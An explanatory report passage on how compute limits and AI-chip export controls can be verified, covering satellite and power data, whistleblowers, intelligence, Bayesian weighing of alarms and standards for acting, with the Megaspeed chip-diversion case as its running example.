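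A register of the imported chips' public keys could have settled the argument about numbers. Investigators could have used it to challenge the chips in data centres remotely, test a sample of the rest in the warehouses, and list the chips that nobody could produce. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence only became generally available in May 2026, almost a year after the inspection.

### Satellite images and electricity data

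A satellite image can reveal a large undeclared building, along with its power lines and cooling equipment. An infrared image can show its waste heat. Electricity data can reveal a customer that uses much more power than its stated business should need.

These signals are easier to detect at larger sites. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 10,000 of them draw about 14 megawatts, as much as many ordinary factories. A site with 100,000 draws about 140 megawatts and needs a substation, which is much harder to pass off as ordinary industry. An operator willing to wait ten months for a 10²⁵ FLOP run could use just 1,000 chips and 1.4 megawatts, which would be practically impossible to spot from above.

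Baker and colleagues warn that images may miss a data centre that is underground, underwater or inside another kind of building, and that spreading the work over many small sites weakens the method further. But hiding a site has its own risks. Only a few companies have built data centres underwater, and if an operator hired one, that company's staff could report the project. Images would have been little help with Megaspeed, which rented space in other companies' data centres, because the doubt was about which chips were inside.

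### Asking the staff

A large training project needs many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. The lists exclude many others who might notice something, such as construction workers and suppliers' staff.

If people decide independently, the chance that at least one reports a violation follows the same formula as the chance of finding an altered chip in a sample. It is 94 per cent for 287 people who each have a 1 per cent chance of reporting in a given year, but 3 per cent for 30 carefully chosen people with a 0.1 per cent chance each. The individual chances are invented because nobody knows the real ones, but the contrast explains why researchers disagree about how far to rely on staff to report violations. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues say their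 reliability is unclear, because a state could involve only a small, loyal group in a violation and watch its members closely. AI systems are also taking over some of the engineering, which reduces the number of people who need to know about a violation.

A whistleblower programme could make each person more likely to report. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has declared, since they cannot report a false statement they haven't seen. The programme could also accept anonymous reports, pay rewards and give staff regular in-person meetings with the verifier. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told The Wire China that someone had reported the New Jersey warehouse "out of the goodness of their heart". He supports a bill in Congress that would reward reporting of export violations.

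Interviews can expose a false story even when the people interviewed don't want to help, because 20 engineers who separately describe the same invented project may contradict one another. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detection as a hypothetical aid but do not recommend developing it, because a government could easily abuse it.

Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches* reports that Singaporean police warned Megaspeed's former chief executive for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, but found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over the suspected false declarations. Showing that she had given inaccurate information did not establish where the servers were.

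Staff could also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a chip company would normally know about a change to an existing design, because the change needs several approvals and the company tests for unexpected differences.

### Human, signals and cyber intelligence

Intelligence agencies can look for a hidden site without the operator's consent. Human intelligence comes from recruited sources, signals intelligence from intercepted communications, and cyber intelligence from access to computers. Any of these might reveal a secret purchase, a message about a training run or the run's files. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies.

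States have very unequal intelligence services. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each would want to catch the other. This seems reasonable for judging whether a treaty is working overall. It is less reassuring when one accuses the other and the other denies it, because both also have reasons to mislead.

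In the Megaspeed case, American authorities suspect the former chief executive of spying for China, which calls the claim groundless. Reuters could not verify the spying allegations, according to Head Topics, and American agencies were still trying to determine her relationship with Chinese intelligence. The suspicion concerns one person's contacts, so even if it is correct, it does not show where any servers are, though it might justify a closer look at the company's imports.

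### From a tip to the logs, and back

Investigation and technical monitoring are most useful when each decides where the other looks next.

Suppose an engineer tells a regulator that a data centre declared as inference-only has been training a large model in one of its halls. The regulator then knows which hall to visit and which weeks to examine, and can ask for the hall's power readings, the workload certificates from its chips and the transcripts of any declared training. If the power readings show a steady rhythm that no declared job explains, the allegation no longer depends on the engineer's word alone, and the regulator may not have to reveal that it had a source.

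The opposite route starts with a discrepancy:

- A chip that has stopped replying has a serial number. Investigators can trace its buyer, the shipping company and the bank that handled the payment.
- An unexplained 40,000 chip-days has a place and a date. Investigators can ask who was on duty, who scheduled the jobs and why the records are missing.
- A model whose declared parent does not match in a provenance test has a developer. Investigators can ask where it rented chips and compare the answer with the cloud companies' bills.

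A discrepancy in the technical evidence gives investigators a specific serial number or date to ask about, so they don't have to interview everyone. Without one, an inspector at a company with thousands of employees would hardly know what to ask.

### How much an alarm proves

Some alarms will be false, so an investigator has to judge how much one alarm is worth. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of this result if there is a run / chance of it if there is none)

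A detector might catch 87 per cent of forbidden runs, the figure for the best-hidden runs in the simulated power study, and flag 0.1 per cent of compliant sites. An alarm would then be 870 times as likely at a violating site as at a compliant one (0.87/0.001). A clean result would have a 13 per cent chance at a violating site and a 99.9 per cent chance at a compliant one, so it would divide the odds of a violation by about 7.7.

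| Chance of a violation before the check | After an alarm | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 1 in 77,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1 in 760 |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 12% |

Most alarms in the top row are false, even though the detector is accurate, because violators are so rare. Among 10,000 sites with one violator, the detector will probably catch the violator but will also flag about ten innocent sites. If 100 of the 10,000 sites are violating, it catches 87 of them and still flags only about ten innocent ones.

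Investigation can move a site from one row of the table to another. Suppose one in five violating sites produces a credible tip, and one in 500 compliant sites also does, perhaps because of a grudge or a misunderstanding. A tip then multiplies the odds of a violation by 100. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, it rises to about 1 in 100. An alarm would then make a violation about 90 per cent likely, although neither the tip nor the alarm would have been convincing alone.

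The starting figure is the weakest part of this calculation because nobody knows how often states or companies would break an AI agreement. After the same alarm, two governments that trust the operator to different degrees can put the probability of a violation at 8 per cent and 90 per cent without either making an error.

### When several sources are really one

Multiplying in this way is valid only if the sources go wrong for different reasons. If two detectors, each with the figures above, both give an alarm at the same site and their errors are independent, the alarms multiply the odds of a violation by 870 × 870, or about 757,000. This raises the probability of a violation from 1 in 10,000 to 99 per cent. But if half of each detector's false alarms come from the same cause, such as a scientific program with a regular cycle, both detectors will flag about 0.05 per cent of compliant sites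 at once. The combined factor then falls to about 1,500, and the probability of a violation is only 13 per cent.

Clean results have the same weakness. A location check, a workload certificate and a signed telemetry log may all rely on a key in the same chip. If each independently caught 87 per cent of violations, three clean results would cut the odds of a violation by a factor of about 450. If the only realistic way to deceive any of them is to extract the key, which defeats all three, they cut the odds by a factor of only 7.7. A verifier might therefore gain more from one well-placed informant than from a fourth check that relies on the same key.

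Different kinds of human evidence can also fail for the same reason. A state that keeps its engineers under tight surveillance deters whistleblowers and foreign agencies' human sources, and makes interviews less useful. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", which seems more accurate for a chip log and an interview than for an interview and a whistleblower programme.

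News reports also need to be checked for shared sources. NDTV's account of the Indonesian search repeats The Straits Times, which relied on one official, so the two articles count as one source for what police found. The shipping records that Reuters examined are separate evidence, but only of imports. C4ADS takes its $4.6 billion total for Megaspeed's imports from earlier press reports, so it does not corroborate those reports.

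### Acting on an uncertain finding

Most findings will fall somewhere between innocence and proof. Whether to act depends on the cost of each mistake as well as on the probability. If F is the cost of acting against an innocent operator and M the cost of ignoring a guilty one, acting is worthwhile when the probability p of a violation satisfies

p > F / (F + M)

A short inspection of an innocent site might do a fiftieth as much harm as missing a forbidden run, in which case a 2 per cent chance of a violation is enough to justify inspecting. If ending a treaty by mistake would be nine times as harmful as missing a single violation, a state should be at least 90 per cent sure of a violation before it withdraws. An alarm that implies an 8 per cent chance of a violation would therefore justify an inspection but not a sanction. An agreement could specify in advance that a state first asks for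 an explanation, then for more data, and then for an inspection.

An AI agreement needs a separate rule for refusal to cooperate, because otherwise an operator could keep every finding uncertain by refusing access. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume a violation when a state does not cooperate. An AI agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. This rule is sensible if the requests are limited. Without limits, a rival could force a state into breach by demanding something no state would hand over.

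The law already sets different standards for different actions. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, on its Entity List, as The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* reports. Companies now need a licence to send them American technology, and applications face a "presumption of denial", according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. The department's stated ground was a "significant risk" of activity against American interests, so it did not have to show that either company had diverted a chip.

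A criminal court needs far more evidence, because prosecutors have to prove what the defendant did and usually what he knew. They therefore value private messages, which can provide a kind of evidence that no chip reading could. In another pending case, Fortune (2026) quotes an alleged reply to a draft sales pitch: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA."

### Evidence the accused cannot see

Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said the company had never diverted restricted chips. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* notes that the specific findings behind the decision are unclear. Without them, Alibaba can deny the general charge but not easily rebut it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government has strong evidence or only a suspicion.

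Governments often have good reason to keep such evidence secret. A photograph may reveal what a satellite can see, and a quotation from a meeting may reveal who was there. An agency can sometimes avoid exposing secret information by using it only to choose where to look. If an intercepted message leads inspectors to a warehouse and they find 5,000 undeclared chips, they can present the chips and leave out the message. Technical evidence is especially useful here because anyone can check a signature or repeat a provenance test without knowing what prompted it.

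When no open evidence is found, a panel approved by both sides could review the secret material and publish only its conclusion. Domestic courts have some experience with closed hearings, but rival states would find it much harder to agree on the panel's members. An intelligence agency might still refuse to show the panel its best material.

### Protecting informants and trade secrets

An inspection soon after a tip can expose the person who gave it, particularly if only a few people knew the secret. Regular random inspections reduce this risk. If inspectors visit 20 sites a month at random and add one because of a tip, the operator of that site has little reason to suspect an informant. Requiring every employee to meet with the verifier also protects informants, since nobody stands out by going.

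The operator needs protection as well, because an engineer who can report a hidden run can also describe the company's best training methods. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews and whistleblowing to a narrow set of questions agreed in advance, and keep the reports out of public view. An engineer who answers "Did you work on any run missing from this list?" reveals much less than one who answers "What did you work on?" These limits won't stop a determined spy, but companies already risk leaks whenever an employee leaves for a competitor.

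### Guarding against abuse

A system for watching large data centres could give a government far more information than it needs to check a compute limit. Officials might use it to learn a foreign company's secrets or to harass a domestic one. Competitors might submit false tips. Baker and colleagues also worry that verification could slow innovation and concentrate power, especially where the monitoring equipment can also disable chips. They would restrict verification to large-scale use, inspect the monitoring devices closely, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

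Safeguards against too little enforcement are also necessary. Notizie.it's *Megaspeed sotto indagine USA* (2026) relays a report that a Commerce Department inquiry stopped suddenly in late 2025 after an email from Nvidia's chief lawyer. In a joint statement, the two departments said they were correcting inaccurate reporting but did not specify which reports they meant. According to The Business Times, Democrats in the House of Representatives have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the department's handling of the case, which nobody has established. A fixed deadline for answering each alarm and an independent record of why it was closed would make such questions easier to settle.

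### What would be enough, and for whom

| | Domestic regulator | Export-control agency | Treaty between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Can compel records, interviews and searches | Can compel companies at home, but needs the host country's help abroad | Only what the treaty grants |
| Main fact to establish | Whether the reported training compute is accurate | Where the chips are and who uses them | Whether the other side is hiding a run |
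| Enough to investigate | A discrepancy or a credible tip | A gap between imports and known capacity | A discrepancy that both sides accept as grounds for a visit |
| Enough to act | Documents or testimony that would stand up in court | A serious risk for refusing a licence, proof of guilt for a prosecution | Several independent sources, at least some of which other states can check |

A domestic regulator can accept a modest chance of detection if the penalty is high. If cheating saves a company $100 million and the regulator catches one cheat in ten, a fine above $1 billion makes the expected penalty larger than the saving. Signed training records, pooled cloud bills and a protected channel for staff to report violations would probably be enough, because managers also face legal risk themselves.

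An export-control agency can refuse a licence on weaker evidence than it needs to prosecute. For most decisions it needs a reliable chip count and some idea of the final user, so combining attested location checks with customs data would be a large improvement. Deterrence is harder when chips are so profitable and sentences are sometimes short. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a man to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026).

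A treaty has no court to fine a state or police to search it, so each side would rely on its own judgement. A state might therefore withdraw based on secret intelligence it could never show to anyone else. To persuade its allies, however, it would need evidence they could examine, such as a chip that failed a challenge or a site that inspectors were not allowed to enter.

It would also need the evidence quickly. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and blacklisted it in November 2026. In the 692 days between the end of 2024 and that decision, an operator with 10,000 H100s could have completed 23 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, one after another. The New Jersey operation took under a month from tip to seizure, but American agents carried it out in the United States and didn't need a foreign government's cooperation. A treaty would have to guarantee access within days for an inspection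 to interrupt a run of that size.
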